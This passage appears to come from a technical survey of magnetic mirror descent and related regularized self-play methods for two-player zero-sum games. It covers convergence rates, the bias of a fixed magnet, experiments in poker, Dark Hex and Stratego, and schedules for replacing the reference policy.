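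Sokota and colleagues saw the same pattern in matrix games built from single turns of a two-player version of Diplomacy, with up to 50 actions per player. They scaled payoffs between 0 and 1, which makes η = α the largest allowed step. The divergence fell exponentially, and faster at higher temperatures. Convergence was faster still with steps above the limit.

It therefore makes sense to start at the guaranteed step and lengthen it, provided there is some way to notice when it has become too long. The divergence to π_α is no use for this, because π_α is unknown during training. A computable substitute is the most a player could gain in the regularized game by deviating from the current policy:

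α ln Σ ρ(y) exp( q(y)/α ) + α KL(π, ρ).

Regularized exploitability is zero only at the regularized equilibrium. In the example with α = 0.2, it falls from 0.0136 at the uniform policy to 0.0057 after two updates. Sokota and colleagues tracked its two-player version in games too large for their reference solver. Ordinary exploitability is a poor substitute because it doesn't go to zero in a run with a fixed magnet.

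### Payoffs estimated from samples

A weak pull has a further drawback when the payoffs are sampled. EGPO's analysis indicates the size of the effect, although it covers extragradient updates. If the payoff estimates have independent noise with variance parameter σ², the bound on the expected divergence still falls at a linear rate, but it levels off at 4σ² ln(3n)/α, so dividing α by ten makes this floor ten times higher.

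Sokota and colleagues tested sampled payoffs in the Diplomacy matrix games. Each player drew one action, saw only its own reward, and estimated that action's payoff by dividing the reward by the action's probability. This estimate is correct on average but very noisy for rare actions. They divided the guaranteed step by 10√t at update t, and the policies approached the regularized equilibrium in all four games, although no theorem ensures this. Replacing the estimate with a running average of past rewards, which is biased but less noisy, appeared to speed up convergence.

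A learner that samples only from its own policy may never see the response it most needs to learn about, which is a worse problem than noise that averages out. In *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization*, Nan, Li and colleagues (2026) study a language-model method that uses a fixed reference policy as the magnet and estimates the magnetic update from sampled comparisons. They construct a preference game in which, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's policy stays a constant distance from equilibrium as long as the number of samples is below about δ e^(1/(4α))/4. For δ = 0.1, this threshold is about 6,700 samples at α = 0.02 and 1.8 billion at α = 0.01. At α = 0.2 it is less than one sample, so the result is vacuous.

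The theorem's count of updates can't be treated as a count of comparisons, as this game shows, though it is a single game made deliberately difficult and doesn't show how typical preferences behave. Lowering α from 0.02 to 0.01 requires four times as many updates when payoffs are exact, but when they are sampled, it can in the worst case prevent the method from reaching the equilibrium.

### The bias of a fixed magnet

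All of this favors a strong pull, but the stronger the pull, the farther the limit can lie from the Nash equilibrium. With a uniform magnet and α = 0.2, the three-response game converges to about (.441, .206, .354), while the Nash equilibrium is (.286, .143, .571), so A gets too much probability and C too little. Against this policy, A scores 0.4 × .206 − 0.1 × .354 = .047, so an opponent who always answers A wins 54.7 percent of the time. More updates don't help, because the policy has already reached the limit given by the theorem.

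Weaker pulls reduce the error at the cost already described:

| α | Largest guaranteed η | Updates for a thousandfold cut | Limit (A, B, C) | Exploitability of the limit | α ln 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 31 | (.441, .206, .354) | .047 | .220 |
| 0.1 | 0.625 | 114 | (.434, .148, .418) | .017 | .110 |
| 0.02 | 0.125 | 2,767 | (.327, .128, .545) | .007 | .022 |

The uniform policy has an exploitability of .100, and the limit at α = 0.2 is still about half as exploitable. As α decreases, the limit also doesn't move in a straight line from uniform to equilibrium. At α = 0.1, the share of B is close to its equilibrium value, but the share of A is still about 50% too large.

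The last column is a general bound on the exploitability, and it follows directly from the definition of the regularized equilibrium. Suppose an opponent plays some other policy π′ against π_α. In the regularized game no deviation is profitable, so the opponent's payoff minus its magnet penalty is at most what π_α gets against itself, which is zero minus its own penalty:

payoff of π′ against π_α ≤ α KL(π′, ρ) − α KL(π_α, ρ) ≤ α KL(π′, ρ).

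No deviation can gain more than α times its KL divergence from the magnet ρ. A policy that always gives one response y has divergence −ln ρ(y). If the magnet is uniform over n responses, this equals ln n, the largest divergence any policy can have, so the exploitability is at most α ln n.

In the example, the bound is loose at .220, while the opponent's actual gain is .047. The exact gain is α [ KL(π′, ρ) − KL(π_α, ρ) − KL(π′, π_α) ], which for "always A" is 0.2 × (1.099 − .045 − .820) = .047. Most of the gap comes from the last term, which the derivation drops. That term is large whenever the deviation π′ is far from π_α, as a deterministic policy usually is.

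EGPO uses a bound of this kind to turn a solver for the regularized game into one for the original. To bring the duality gap below ε, it sets α = ε/(4 ln n) with a uniform magnet. The gap counts both players' gains, so the bias contributes at most 2α ln n = ε/2, leaving at least ε/2 for the error from incomplete convergence. With this α, the number of updates grows roughly as 1/ε² under the magnetic step rule, compared with about 1/ε for EGPO. Moving the magnet during training can remove the bias without a tiny α.

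### Language models and the size of the bound

For three responses, ln n is 1.1 and the bound is informative. For a language model, the relevant number is −ln ρ(y), the negative log-probability of an entire response under the reference model, which is a sum over tokens. If the reference model gives each token a probability of about 0.37 on average, each contributes about 1 nat (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms), and a 300-token response has a divergence of about 300 nats.

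With α = 0.1, the bound then limits the gain of an opponent who always gives this response to at most 30. No opponent can gain more than one half in a preference game, so the bound gives no information. Lowering it to 0.01 would require α = 0.00003, and at that temperature the guaranteed step size implies about 1.6 billion updates for a thousandfold reduction.

The bias can be small even when the bound is empty. The bound also remains useful for opponents that stay close to the magnet, some of which are strong. For example, an opponent might draw 64 responses from the reference model and submit the best by any criterion. It then gives no response more than 64 times its reference probability, so its divergence from the magnet is at most ln 64, or 4.2 nats. Against the regularized equilibrium with α = 0.01, it wins at most 54.2 percent of the time. The bound is uninformative for opponents that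 rely on responses the reference model would almost never write.

The regularized equilibrium can't put probability freely on such responses either. As in the three-response game, the odds between two responses can differ from their odds in the reference model by a factor of at most e^(1/α), which is about 22,000, or 10 nats, at α = 0.1. A single response that starts 300 nats below another in log probability therefore stays negligible however often it wins. A practical run may still succeed because good answers to a prompt are rarely unique. Thousands of wordings can share the same content, and the reference model may already give them a fair amount of probability in total.

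## Running the method in poker-like games

Unlike a response to a prompt, which is a single choice, a hand of poker is a series of choices. Magnetic mirror descent can either update a plan for the whole game at once or update the probabilities at each decision point separately. Sokota and colleagues proved linear convergence only for whole-game updates, but every neural-network version described below updates each decision point separately.

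### Whole plans and separate decisions

The sequence form describes a policy by the probability of each series of the player's own actions. Suppose the first player in Kuhn poker holds a queen, checks 80 percent of the time, and calls half the time if the opponent bets. The series "check, then call" is assigned 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, which leaves out the probabilities of the deal and the opponent's bet.

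Let x and y be the two players' lists of such numbers, and let A be a table of payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of the deal that led to it. The expected payoff is then xᵀAy, which is linear in each player's list, as in a matrix game. This linearity implies the monotonicity used in the convergence proof. If we wrote the payoff in terms of the probabilities at single decisions instead, it would contain products of a player's own probabilities, and the proof would no longer apply.

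The sequence form also needs its own measure of distance, which comes from the dilated entropy. The dilated entropy is the sum of the entropies at all of a player's decision points, each weighted by the probability that the player's own earlier actions lead there. The update still has an exact solution, which a program computes from the last decisions back to the first.

In the behavioral form, a policy is a separate distribution over actions at each decision point, and the closed-form update given earlier applies at each one. An action's payoff is what the player would receive on average if both players otherwise followed their current policies. A learner can estimate it by playing games and averaging the payoffs that followed each action, as reinforcement learning algorithms normally do.

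The two forms lead to different equilibria. With a uniform magnet, the sequence form converges to the quantal response equilibrium of the matrix game whose actions are complete plans. A fixed point of the behavioral form is an agent quantal response equilibrium, in which each decision satisfies the quantal response condition as if a separate agent made it. Both approach Nash equilibria as the temperature goes to zero, but they can differ greatly at high temperatures. If the temperature α is so high that payoffs hardly matter, the sequence form gives equal weight to the first player's three plans for a given card (bet, check and fold, check and call), so the player checks two times in three, compared with half the time in the behavioral form.

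The same temperature also regularizes play by a different amount in each form. A second player who holds a jack and faces a bet loses one chip by folding and two by calling. With α = 0.2, the behavioral equilibrium makes folding e⁵, or about 148, times as likely as calling. The sequence form first multiplies the one-chip difference by the probability that the deal and the opponent's actions lead to this situation. The player gets a jack one time in three, and if the opponent then bets half the time, the difference shrinks to 1/6 of a chip. Folding is then only 2.3 times as likely as calling, so a temperature tuned for one form is unlikely to suit the other.

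Payoffs weighted in this way are called counterfactual values, and provably sound methods for sequential games have usually relied on them. Estimating them from sampled games requires dividing by the probabilities of the learner's own earlier actions, which makes the estimates very noisy when games are long. *A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gave the first proof that a policy-gradient method can approach a regularized equilibrium in self-play without them. The guarantee is for the best policy of the run, which may not be the last, so a user would still have to find out which saved policy to keep.

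### Fixed temperature in four small games

Sokota and colleagues tested both forms in Kuhn poker, 2x2 Abrupt Dark Hex, four-sided Liar's Dice and Leduc poker. In Dark Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board with stones, without seeing the opponent's stones. "Abrupt" means a player who picks an occupied cell loses the turn. In Liar's Dice, the players roll dice in private and make bids about them. The four games have 54, 471, 8,176 and 9,300 possible histories, respectively, not counting chance events and finished games. They are small enough to compute every payoff exactly, so the main tests had no sampling noise.

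The sequence-form experiments used the step size α/L². In Kuhn poker, each deal has probability 1/6 and a player can win at most two chips, so L is 1/3 and the step size is 9α. The resulting policies were compared with equilibria computed by Gambit, a standard game-theory program. In Kuhn poker and Dark Hex, the divergence from equilibrium fell exponentially, and faster at higher temperatures. The other two games were too large for Gambit to find this type of equilibrium, but what players could gain by changing strategy in the regularized game also fell exponentially. Omitting the curvature factor from the step-size rule evidently did no harm in these four games.

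The behavioral form, with the smaller step α/10, approached the agent equilibrium in every game and at every temperature tested. The distance to equilibrium sometimes rose between updates, but over long stretches it fell at a roughly linear rate. This is good evidence that the behavioral form converges in small games with exact payoffs, and it explains why researchers later used it without a proof. The runs also reached low exploitability, though a fixed temperature leaves the bias described earlier.

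### Lowering the temperature

To approach a Nash equilibrium, Sokota and colleagues kept the uniform magnet and lowered the temperature and the step size together. They chose a separate schedule for each game, with t counting updates:

| Game | Step size η | Temperature α |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 1/√t | 1/√t |
| 2x2 Abrupt Dark Hex | 1/√t | 1/√t |
| Four-sided Liar's Dice | 2/√t | 1/√t |
| Leduc poker | 1/√t | 5/√t |

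Because the step size η and the temperature α fall at the same rate, a step that satisfies η ≤ α/L² at the start satisfies it throughout. The matrix-game theorem also suggests why the policy can keep up with the regularized equilibrium as it moves. With both settings at 1/√t, αη equals 1/t, so update t multiplies the divergence from the current equilibrium by at most t/(t+1). Between update t and update 4t, the temperature halves and these factors multiply to 1/4, so an old error would shrink to a quarter.

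This is only a heuristic, since the equilibrium moves during those updates. Sokota and colleagues left convergence under a falling temperature as an open problem, and Holeček and Lisý still knew of no proof in 2026. The step-size rule may also be stricter than necessary here. In the matrix games taken from Diplomacy, Sokota and colleagues kept the step size at 0.1 while lowering the temperature as 1/(5√t). This breaks the rule after about 64 updates, even with centered payoffs, but exploitability kept falling.

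The main comparison was with counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), long the standard method for solving games small enough to store as a table. At each decision point, CFR keeps a running total of each action's regret, which is how much better the action would have done than the policy it played, measured in counterfactual values. It then plays actions in proportion to their positive totals. Reducing regret at every decision point reduces it for the whole game, so the average policy approaches a Nash equilibrium. A variant, CFR+, resets negative totals to zero, which usually makes it much faster.

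CFR+ performed best in the four games. Magnetic mirror descent did about as well as plain CFR or better, and so did a version with a moving magnet. Magnetic mirror descent was evaluated on its last policy, with no averaging. In Leduc poker, it also needed far fewer iterations than friction follow-the-regularized-leader. CFR+ is still the better choice for someone who only needs to solve a small game. The result matters more for larger games, because the magnetic update uses only quantities that a standard reinforcement learning program already computes.

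Magnetic mirror descent compared less favorably when the players learned from sampled games. Monte Carlo CFR generally did better than magnetic mirror descent with simple unbiased payoff estimates. However, Monte Carlo CFR mixed its policy with uniformly random play when collecting data, while magnetic mirror descent sampled only from its current policy, which made its estimates for rare actions noisier. The temperatures for magnetic mirror descent also had to start much higher. In Leduc poker, the schedule was α = 300/√t, which takes 90,000 updates to fall to 1.

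### The first neural-network tests

Sokota and colleagues then trained networks on 3x3 Abrupt Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, in which players can't see each other's marks. They adapted the PPO code from the software library RLlib. They used a uniform magnet and set both α and η to 0.05 √(10 million / t), with t now counting steps of play, so both fell from about 0.16 after one million steps to 0.05 at the end of training, after ten million.

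The games were too large for the team to compute exploitability exactly. They instead trained an opponent against each finished policy for ten million steps, using a standard algorithm called DQN, and recorded its average score over 2,000 games. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. The baselines were ordinary PPO and neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which trains a network to beat an average of its own past policies. The table gives averages over five training runs with different random seeds:

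| Policy | Abrupt Dark Hex | Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe |
|---|---|---|
| Always the first legal action | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Uniformly random | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| PPO, 10 million steps | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| NFSP, 10 million steps | 0.59 | 0.78 |
| Magnetic, 1 million steps | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Magnetic, 10 million steps | 0.20 | 0.15 |

Every magnetic run was harder to exploit after one million steps than any baseline run after ten million. Still, a score of 0.20 in Dark Hex, which has no draws, means the trained opponent won 60 percent of its games. A better opponent might have won more, so these figures are lower bounds on exploitability.

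In direct play, the magnetic policies beat NFSP by only 0.12 points per game in Dark Hex and 0.27 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. Trained policies can have similar win rates against each other but differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to an opponent trained to beat them.

The paper gives two caveats about NFSP, which affect the comparison in opposite directions. NFSP ran with settings taken from an example for Leduc poker, which were probably weaker than RLlib's defaults for PPO. But NFSP was given the legal moves, while PPO and the magnetic method had to learn them from small penalties. The parameters α and η were also tuned for the magnetic method, while the baselines were left at their defaults. This matters most for PPO, because RLlib's default entropy bonus is zero. The PPO baseline therefore had no pull toward a uniform magnet, and its failure is little evidence of how PPO would perform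 with one.

### Seven thousand runs with exact exploitability

Rudolph and colleagues tested PPO with a proper entropy bonus on five games: ordinary and abrupt versions of Dark Hex and Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe on 3x3 boards, and a larger form of Liar's Dice. These games have between 6 and 27 million decision points, while Leduc poker has 936. The researchers also replaced the trained opponent with an exact calculation of exploitability, which takes about 30 to 90 seconds in each of the four board games, and released the code.

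The team ran magnetic mirror descent as PPO with an entropy bonus and an added KL penalty for moving away from the current policy. The magnet was again uniform, but the temperature stayed constant. They compared it with PPO, a PPO variant called phasic policy gradient, Regularized Nash Dynamics, NFSP, and two other methods designed for games, PSRO and ESCHER. PSRO repeatedly adds a best response to a growing pool of policies, and ESCHER adapts CFR to neural networks. The team tested 50 randomly drawn settings per game for each method, with three seeds each. They then reran the five best settings with ten new seeds so that a lucky tuning run couldn't decide the result.

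The magnetic method, PPO and phasic policy gradient performed about equally well, and none of the other methods beat them. NFSP and Regularized Nash Dynamics came close in some games, PSRO did well only occasionally, and ESCHER was never competitive. The results support pulling the policy toward random play, but they give no reason to prefer the exact magnetic update to PPO when a network learns from samples.

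The strength of the pull mattered a lot. On average, the best entropy coefficients were between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular reinforcement learning libraries are between 0 and 0.01. Someone who runs PPO on a game with these defaults will probably see poor play and may wrongly blame the algorithm. The right scale depends on the payoffs, since α must double when every payoff doubles to keep the same equilibrium.

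Rudolph and colleagues consider the question open. Four of the five games are similar, and they tested only one method from each rival family, although dozens of variants exist. They stopped training at ten million steps, although preliminary tests showed exploitability still falling at that point. Some methods might also need settings far from their defaults.

Networks were also far less precise than tables. A version of CFR that discounts old regrets reduced exploitability to about 0.001 in Abrupt Dark Hex and 0.0004 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe after 512 passes through the game. The team reran the 2022 neural test to check their code, and the magnetic method scored about 0.20 and 0.14 in the same two games against a trained opponent.

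### A fixed magnet in larger games

NashDreamer (Holeček and Lisý, September 2026) trains a network to imitate the rules of a game, then lets the players practice inside this learned model. This is meant to reduce the number of real games needed when playing them takes a lot of resources. Holeček and Lisý tested magnetic mirror descent and Regularized Nash Dynamics, each with and without the learned model, using ten seeds. They used the fixed uniform magnet and the same settings for every game, taken from Rudolph and colleagues.

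In the smaller games, where exploitability could be computed exactly, magnetic mirror descent without the learned model improved faster than Regularized Nash Dynamics. The learned model added little there, and its default version made play worse in Leduc poker because it mixed up the private cards. It did speed up learning in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe. Magnetic mirror descent eventually settled at the same level with or without it, while Regularized Nash Dynamics inside the learned model kept improving.

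Two larger games gave mixed results. One was Goofspiel, in which players bid cards from their hands for prizes, here with 13 cards, and the other was Battleship on a 5x5 board. Holeček and Lisý trained ten PPO opponents for each side and added up the best scores for the two sides, which gives a lower bound on twice the exploitability. The scores after 30,000 training batches, where lower is better, were:

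| Method | Goofspiel | Battleship |
|---|---|---|
| Magnetic mirror descent | 0.73 | 1.02 |
| Magnetic, with learned model | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Regularized Nash Dynamics | 0.36 | 1.16 |
| Regularized Nash Dynamics, with learned model | 0.17 | 1.17 |

In Goofspiel, magnetic mirror descent had nearly stopped improving, going from 0.74 to 0.73 over the last 10,000 batches, while Regularized Nash Dynamics went from 0.45 to 0.36. One would expect such a plateau from a fixed magnet and a constant temperature. Regularized Nash Dynamics avoids the bias they introduce by periodically replacing its reference policy. But magnetic mirror descent's settings weren't tuned for Goofspiel, so a poor choice of temperature or step size could also explain the gap. In Battleship, magnetic mirror descent was ahead and still improving, although without the learned model its lead was within the spread between seeds.

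### Stratego

The largest test so far is Ataraxos, a program for the board game Stratego described in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025; first titled *Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search*). In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways, and a piece's type stays hidden until it fights another piece. Earlier work, including DeepNash, had not reached the level of the best human players.

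Ataraxos uses one network to arrange the pieces and another to move them. The magnet for moves is a fixed policy that picks a movable piece at random and then one of that piece's legal moves at random. If only two pieces can move, one with nine legal moves and the other with one, this policy moves each piece half the time, whereas a uniform choice among all legal moves would move the first piece 90 percent of the time. The arrangement network has an entropy bonus instead.

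Both pulls and the move network's learning rate decrease during training. Sokota and colleagues found that weakening the pull too slowly left the program underdeveloped. Weakening it too quickly brought rapid early gains, but then play became too predictable, the program lost much of its capacity to learn, and it was often easy to exploit. The program limits its updates through clipping and the learning rate, as well as the KL penalty for leaving the current policy, so its update resembles the magnetic update but doesn't follow the formula exactly.

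Ataraxos returns to the exact formula when it plays. Before each move, a third network generates many possible arrangements of the opponent's hidden pieces. The program plays out each candidate move under these arrangements, estimates its payoff, and performs one magnetic update on the current decision only. It then draws its move from the updated policy. This step can be larger than a training step because the payoff estimates are better and the change doesn't affect other positions. In matches, the search used 1,000 simulated continuations, each up to 40 moves deep, and took about 1.3 seconds per move.

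Training the playing networks took one week on 16 H100 graphics processors, and training the guessing network took another four days on four of them. The whole system cost a few thousand dollars to train. The playing networks used about 1/500 of DeepNash's computing cost and 1/30 of its games. Much of the cost saving came from a very fast simulator, so it can't all be attributed to the magnetic update.

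Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, winning 15, losing one and drawing four. Niemeijer knew the program would not adapt to him, and he had time between games to look for weaknesses. At the 2025 world championship, the program won 38 of 40 games against attendees. Nobody can compute exact exploitability for a game this large, and these results don't measure how close the policy is to equilibrium. However, an expert who can adapt is a harder test than a fixed program.

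The team used the same approach in three more games. In Barrage Stratego, which has eight pieces per side, the program played four 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players and won them all. It also set new records in Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and beat the best existing programs at dou dizhu, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. Neither Hanabi nor dou dizhu is a two-player zero-sum game, so the convergence theorem would not apply to them even with exact payoffs and a fixed temperature.

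## Choosing the magnet and deciding when to move it

Ataraxos kept its magnet fixed and gradually weakened the pull, whereas Regularized Nash Dynamics keeps the pull constant and periodically replaces its reference policy. Anyone who wants a Nash equilibrium rather than a regularized one has to change something during training, either the temperature or the magnet. The main options are:

| Schedule | Rule | Intended limit |
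|---|---|---|
| Fixed uniform magnet | ρ uniform, α constant | Quantal response equilibrium |
| Fixed informed magnet | ρ a chosen policy, α constant | Regularized equilibrium around that policy |
| Falling temperature | ρ fixed, α falls toward zero | Nash equilibrium |
| Periodic replacement | ρ becomes the current policy every K updates, α constant | Nash equilibrium |
| Trailing average | ρ moves slightly toward the current policy at every update, α constant | Nash equilibrium |

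### Leaving the magnet in place

A fixed uniform magnet needs no storage and has the strongest guarantee, which is linear convergence of the last policy. Its weakness is the bias described earlier.

The guarantee of Sokota and colleagues also covers fixed magnets that aren't uniform, such as a network trained to imitate people. A magnet close to equilibrium reduces the bias, and one that is an equilibrium removes it. A poorly chosen magnet biases the policy more than a uniform one does. Suppose the magnet in the three-response game is (.8, .1, .1), perhaps because earlier training on a reward model favored A. With α = 0.2, the policy converges to about (.821, .024, .155), which gives A even more probability than the magnet does. The policy's exploitability is .077, compared with .047 when the magnet is uniform.

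In *Steering Equilibrium Selection in Regularized Self-Play via the Reference Policy*, Leal (2026) measured this drawback in small games whose equilibria are known exactly. When the magnet was a fixed mixture of an equilibrium policy and the uniform policy, the two players could together gain between 0.08 and 0.25 by deviating.

### Lowering the temperature

Keeping the magnet and lowering α moves the regularized equilibrium toward a Nash equilibrium, though Sokota and colleagues left convergence under this schedule unproved.

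In *Adaptively Perturbed Mirror Descent for Learning in Games*, Abe, Ariu and colleagues (2023) cite earlier work on a related method, iterative Tikhonov regularization, in which players follow payoff gradients with a penalty that shrinks over time. This method provably converges in the limit. However, the penalty stabilizes the game, so a learning rate that suits a strong penalty can be too large once the penalty weakens. Abe and colleagues report that the difficulty of choosing the learning rate often prevents fast convergence.

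In their 2020 experiments on Leduc poker, Perolat and colleagues trained a network while lowering the temperature exponentially from 1 to a chosen final value. Training could diverge when the final value was low. The best result came from a final value of 0.05, where the two players' gains from deviating totaled 0.10, compared with 0.12 for neural fictitious self-play.

### Why replacing the magnet works

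The alternative is to keep α constant and move the magnet. Training then has two nested loops. The inner loop updates the policy while the magnet stays fixed, and the outer loop replaces the magnet with the current policy each time the inner loop ends.

Suppose each inner loop runs long enough to reach the regularized equilibrium exactly. Call the magnet ρ, its regularized equilibrium π, and the payoffs against π by q. Then

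ln π(y) = ln ρ(y) + q(y)/α − ln Z,

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Averaging both sides over responses drawn from π gives KL(π, ρ) = −ln Z, because π ties with itself. Averaging over a Nash equilibrium π⋆ instead, and substituting for ln Z, gives

KL(π⋆, π) = KL(π⋆, ρ) − KL(π, ρ) − (1/α) Σ π⋆(y) q(y).

The last sum is the equilibrium policy's payoff against π, which is never negative. So the new policy is closer to equilibrium than the old magnet was, by at least KL(π, ρ), the distance it moved. A fixed point, where the policy stops moving, is a Nash equilibrium if it gives every response positive probability.

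The same calculation showed that plain mirror descent drifts away from equilibrium. Plain mirror descent uses payoffs against the old policy, whereas the regularized equilibrium satisfies a condition on payoffs against the new one, which reverses the sign of the change. In optimization, the exact version is called the proximal point method.

In the three-response game with α = 0.2, the first inner loop starts from the uniform magnet and ends at (.441, .206, .354). Making this the new magnet and solving again gives (.471, .123, .406). The next few solutions are:

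| Regularized games solved | A | B | C | KL | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | .333 | .333 | .333 | .143 | .100 |
| 1 | .441 | .206 | .354 | .098 | .047 |
| 2 | .471 | .123 | .406 | .074 | .023 |
| 3 | .445 | .082 | .473 | .060 | .028 |
| 4 | .390 | .066 | .544 | .050 | .026 |
| 5 | .330 | .063 | .608 | .042 | .020 |

The KL divergence falls every time, but the policy spirals inward instead of heading straight for (.286, .143, .571). A's share rises before it falls, and B's drops below its equilibrium value. Exploitability goes up between the second and third solutions, so a temporary rise after a replacement doesn't mean the method has failed.

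The formula for ln π(y) also gives the exploitability of an exact solution from the two policies alone:

exploitability = α × max over y of ln( π(y)/ρ(y) ) − α KL(π, ρ).

For the second solution, C's probability grew by the largest factor, from .354 to .406. Its log ratio is .137, and 0.2 × .137 − 0.2 × .024 = .023, as in the table. Therefore, if the inner loop has converged, a new magnet that gives every response nearly its old probability is nearly unexploitable. It is risky to infer low exploitability from a small move alone, because the magnet may also move very little when the inner loop was too short.

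Perolat and colleagues proved a version of this argument for sequential games with hidden information. Their convergence theorem requires every Nash equilibrium to be interior, but they conjectured that the result holds without this condition. The condition is restrictive because good policies usually give some actions zero probability. It fails even in Kuhn poker, where a player with a king never folds to a bet.

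Suppose one response in a preference game beats every other by a margin of at least m, so that the equilibrium always gives that response. Its payoff against π is at least m times the probability that π gives to other responses. Summing the identity above over all magnet replacements shows that these payoffs total at most α ln n if the first magnet is uniform over n responses. The probability of the other responses must therefore go to zero, so the method converges to the winning response.

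### Moving the magnet too early or too late

Nobody solves the inner games exactly, so someone has to decide how many updates to make before each replacement. At one extreme, the magnet moves at every update, so that ρ = πₜ. The update then becomes

πₜ₊₁(y) ∝ πₜ(y) exp( η qₜ(y)/(1 + αη) ),

which is plain mirror descent with a shorter step. The pull has no effect because the policy is always at the magnet, and the game cycles outward as before.

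At the other extreme, the magnet moves so rarely that most updates only refine a biased solution. In the three-response game with α = 0.2 and η = 1.25, about 16 updates reduce the KL divergence between the policy and the regularized equilibrium by a factor of a thousand. Further updates change the policy very little until the magnet moves.

A linear approximation near the Nash equilibrium shows where the best interval lies. Represent the policy's error by a complex number z and the magnet's error by m. One update changes z to

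[ (1 + iηs) z + αη m ] / (1 + αη),

where s ≈ 0.107 is the speed at which the game rotates the policy. After K updates, a replacement sets m equal to z. A trailing magnet instead moves m a fraction r of the way toward z at every update. Working out how much the error shrinks gives the number of updates needed to cut the KL divergence from the Nash equilibrium a thousandfold:

| Magnet | Updates needed |
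|---|---|
| Replaced every 3 updates | moves away |
| Replaced every 5 updates | 1,660 |
| Replaced every 13 updates | 480 |
| Replaced every 50 updates | 1,370 |
| Replaced every 200 updates | 5,500 |
| Trailing, r = 0.5 | moves away |
| Trailing, r = 0.1 | 390 |
| Trailing, r = 0.01 | 1,670 |

An interval of 13 updates is best for periodic replacement. Replacing the magnet too early is worse than replacing it too late, because it can destroy convergence, whereas a late replacement only wastes updates, at least when payoffs are exact. With a fixed magnet and α = 0.02, the same kind of estimate gave 1,430 updates for a thousandfold reduction, and the limit they lead to is still exploitable. Moving the magnet takes fewer updates here and has no bias.

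A higher temperature strengthens the pull toward the magnet, which shortens each inner loop but requires more replacements of the magnet. Near equilibrium, solving each game exactly leaves a fraction 1/(1 + s²/α²) of the KL divergence, which is 99 percent at α = 1, 78 percent at α = 0.2 and 3 percent at α = 0.02. The choice of temperature matters less with a moving magnet than with a fixed one, because a strong pull no longer leaves a permanent error.

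Perolat and colleagues saw this benefit in their poker experiments, where training converged even at very high temperatures. They replaced the reference policy every 40,000 or 75,000 training steps. To avoid a sudden change in the rewards, they blended from the old reference to the new one during the first half of each interval.

### Convergence rates for replaced magnets

The argument for exact solutions doesn't establish how long the inner loops must be. Abe and colleagues answered this question for squared Euclidean distance. Their method, adaptively perturbed mirror descent, penalizes distance from a reference policy, called the slingshot, and replaces the slingshot with the current policy at fixed intervals. In an illustration with α = 1, η = 0.1 and a replacement every 200 updates, the policy settles after each replacement, each time closer to equilibrium.

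Their theorem shows that, with exact payoffs and intervals between magnet replacements that grow in proportion to ln T, a measure of both players' possible gains falls at a rate of ln T/√T for the last policy after T updates. The proof splits the remaining gain into two parts. The first is the distance between the current policy and the regularized equilibrium, which shrinks exponentially within an interval. The second is the distance between that equilibrium and the magnet, which shrinks gradually as the magnet is replaced.

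In a follow-up, Abe, Sakamoto and colleagues (2024), in *Boosting Perturbed Gradient Ascent for Last-Iterate Convergence in Games*, improved the rates by changing the magnet slightly. Let σₖ be the k-th magnet that ordinary replacement would use, with σ₁ the starting policy. Their method pulls toward

(k σₖ + σ₁) / (k + 1).

At first (k = 1) the magnet is simply the starting policy, whose weight then falls to a third at k = 2 and a tenth at k = 9. This makes the magnet move more gradually, and the rates improve as follows:

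| Method | Exact payoffs | Noisy payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary replacement | ln T / √T | ln T / T^(1/10) |
| Replacement with a fading pull toward the start | ln T / T | ln T / T^(1/7) |

Noise makes the bound shrink much more slowly. Ignoring logarithms, halving the bound with exact payoffs takes four times as many updates under ordinary replacement and twice as many under the newer method. With noisy payoffs, it takes about 1,000 and 128 times as many. The noisy results assume that the payoff estimates are correct on average and have bounded variance. These are upper bounds, so actual runs may do much better.

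The intervals in the theorems are also conservative. In the three-response game with α = 0.2 and a run of 10,000 updates, the 2024 theorem requires at least 700 updates between replacements, compared with 13 under the linear approximation. The two figures use different distances and step sizes, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain fully. With noisy payoffs, the theorem's interval is proportional to T^(6/7), which leaves very few replacements. Practitioners should expect to move the magnet much less often with noisy payoffs than with exact ones, because each inner loop needs time to average out the noise.

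In experiments on two zero-sum games with several players, Abe and colleagues found that adaptively perturbed mirror descent clearly outperformed both ordinary and optimistic multiplicative weights, with or without noise. Optimism is the main alternative to a magnet when payoffs are exact. In an earlier experiment with noise, some of the same researchers had found that optimistic multiplicative weights circled the equilibrium instead of reaching it.

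### Regularized Nash Dynamics and DeepNash

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) presents DeepNash, the best-known system that replaces its reference policy during training. DeepNash learned Stratego entirely by self-play, without search. Its learning algorithm, Regularized Nash Dynamics, adds the reference penalty to the rewards, trains the policy until it settles, and then uses that policy as the next reference.

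The game of matching pennies illustrates the algorithm. Each player picks heads or tails, and one of them wins if the choices match. At equilibrium, both players choose heads half the time. In this example, both start with a reference policy that chooses heads 99.9 percent of the time, and the temperature is 0.2. After the first inner loop, one player chooses heads 89.6 percent of the time and the other 26.3 percent. Neither is near one half, but the total KL divergence from equilibrium has dropped from 5.5 to 0.6. Even a very poor reference policy can do little lasting harm if the method keeps replacing it.

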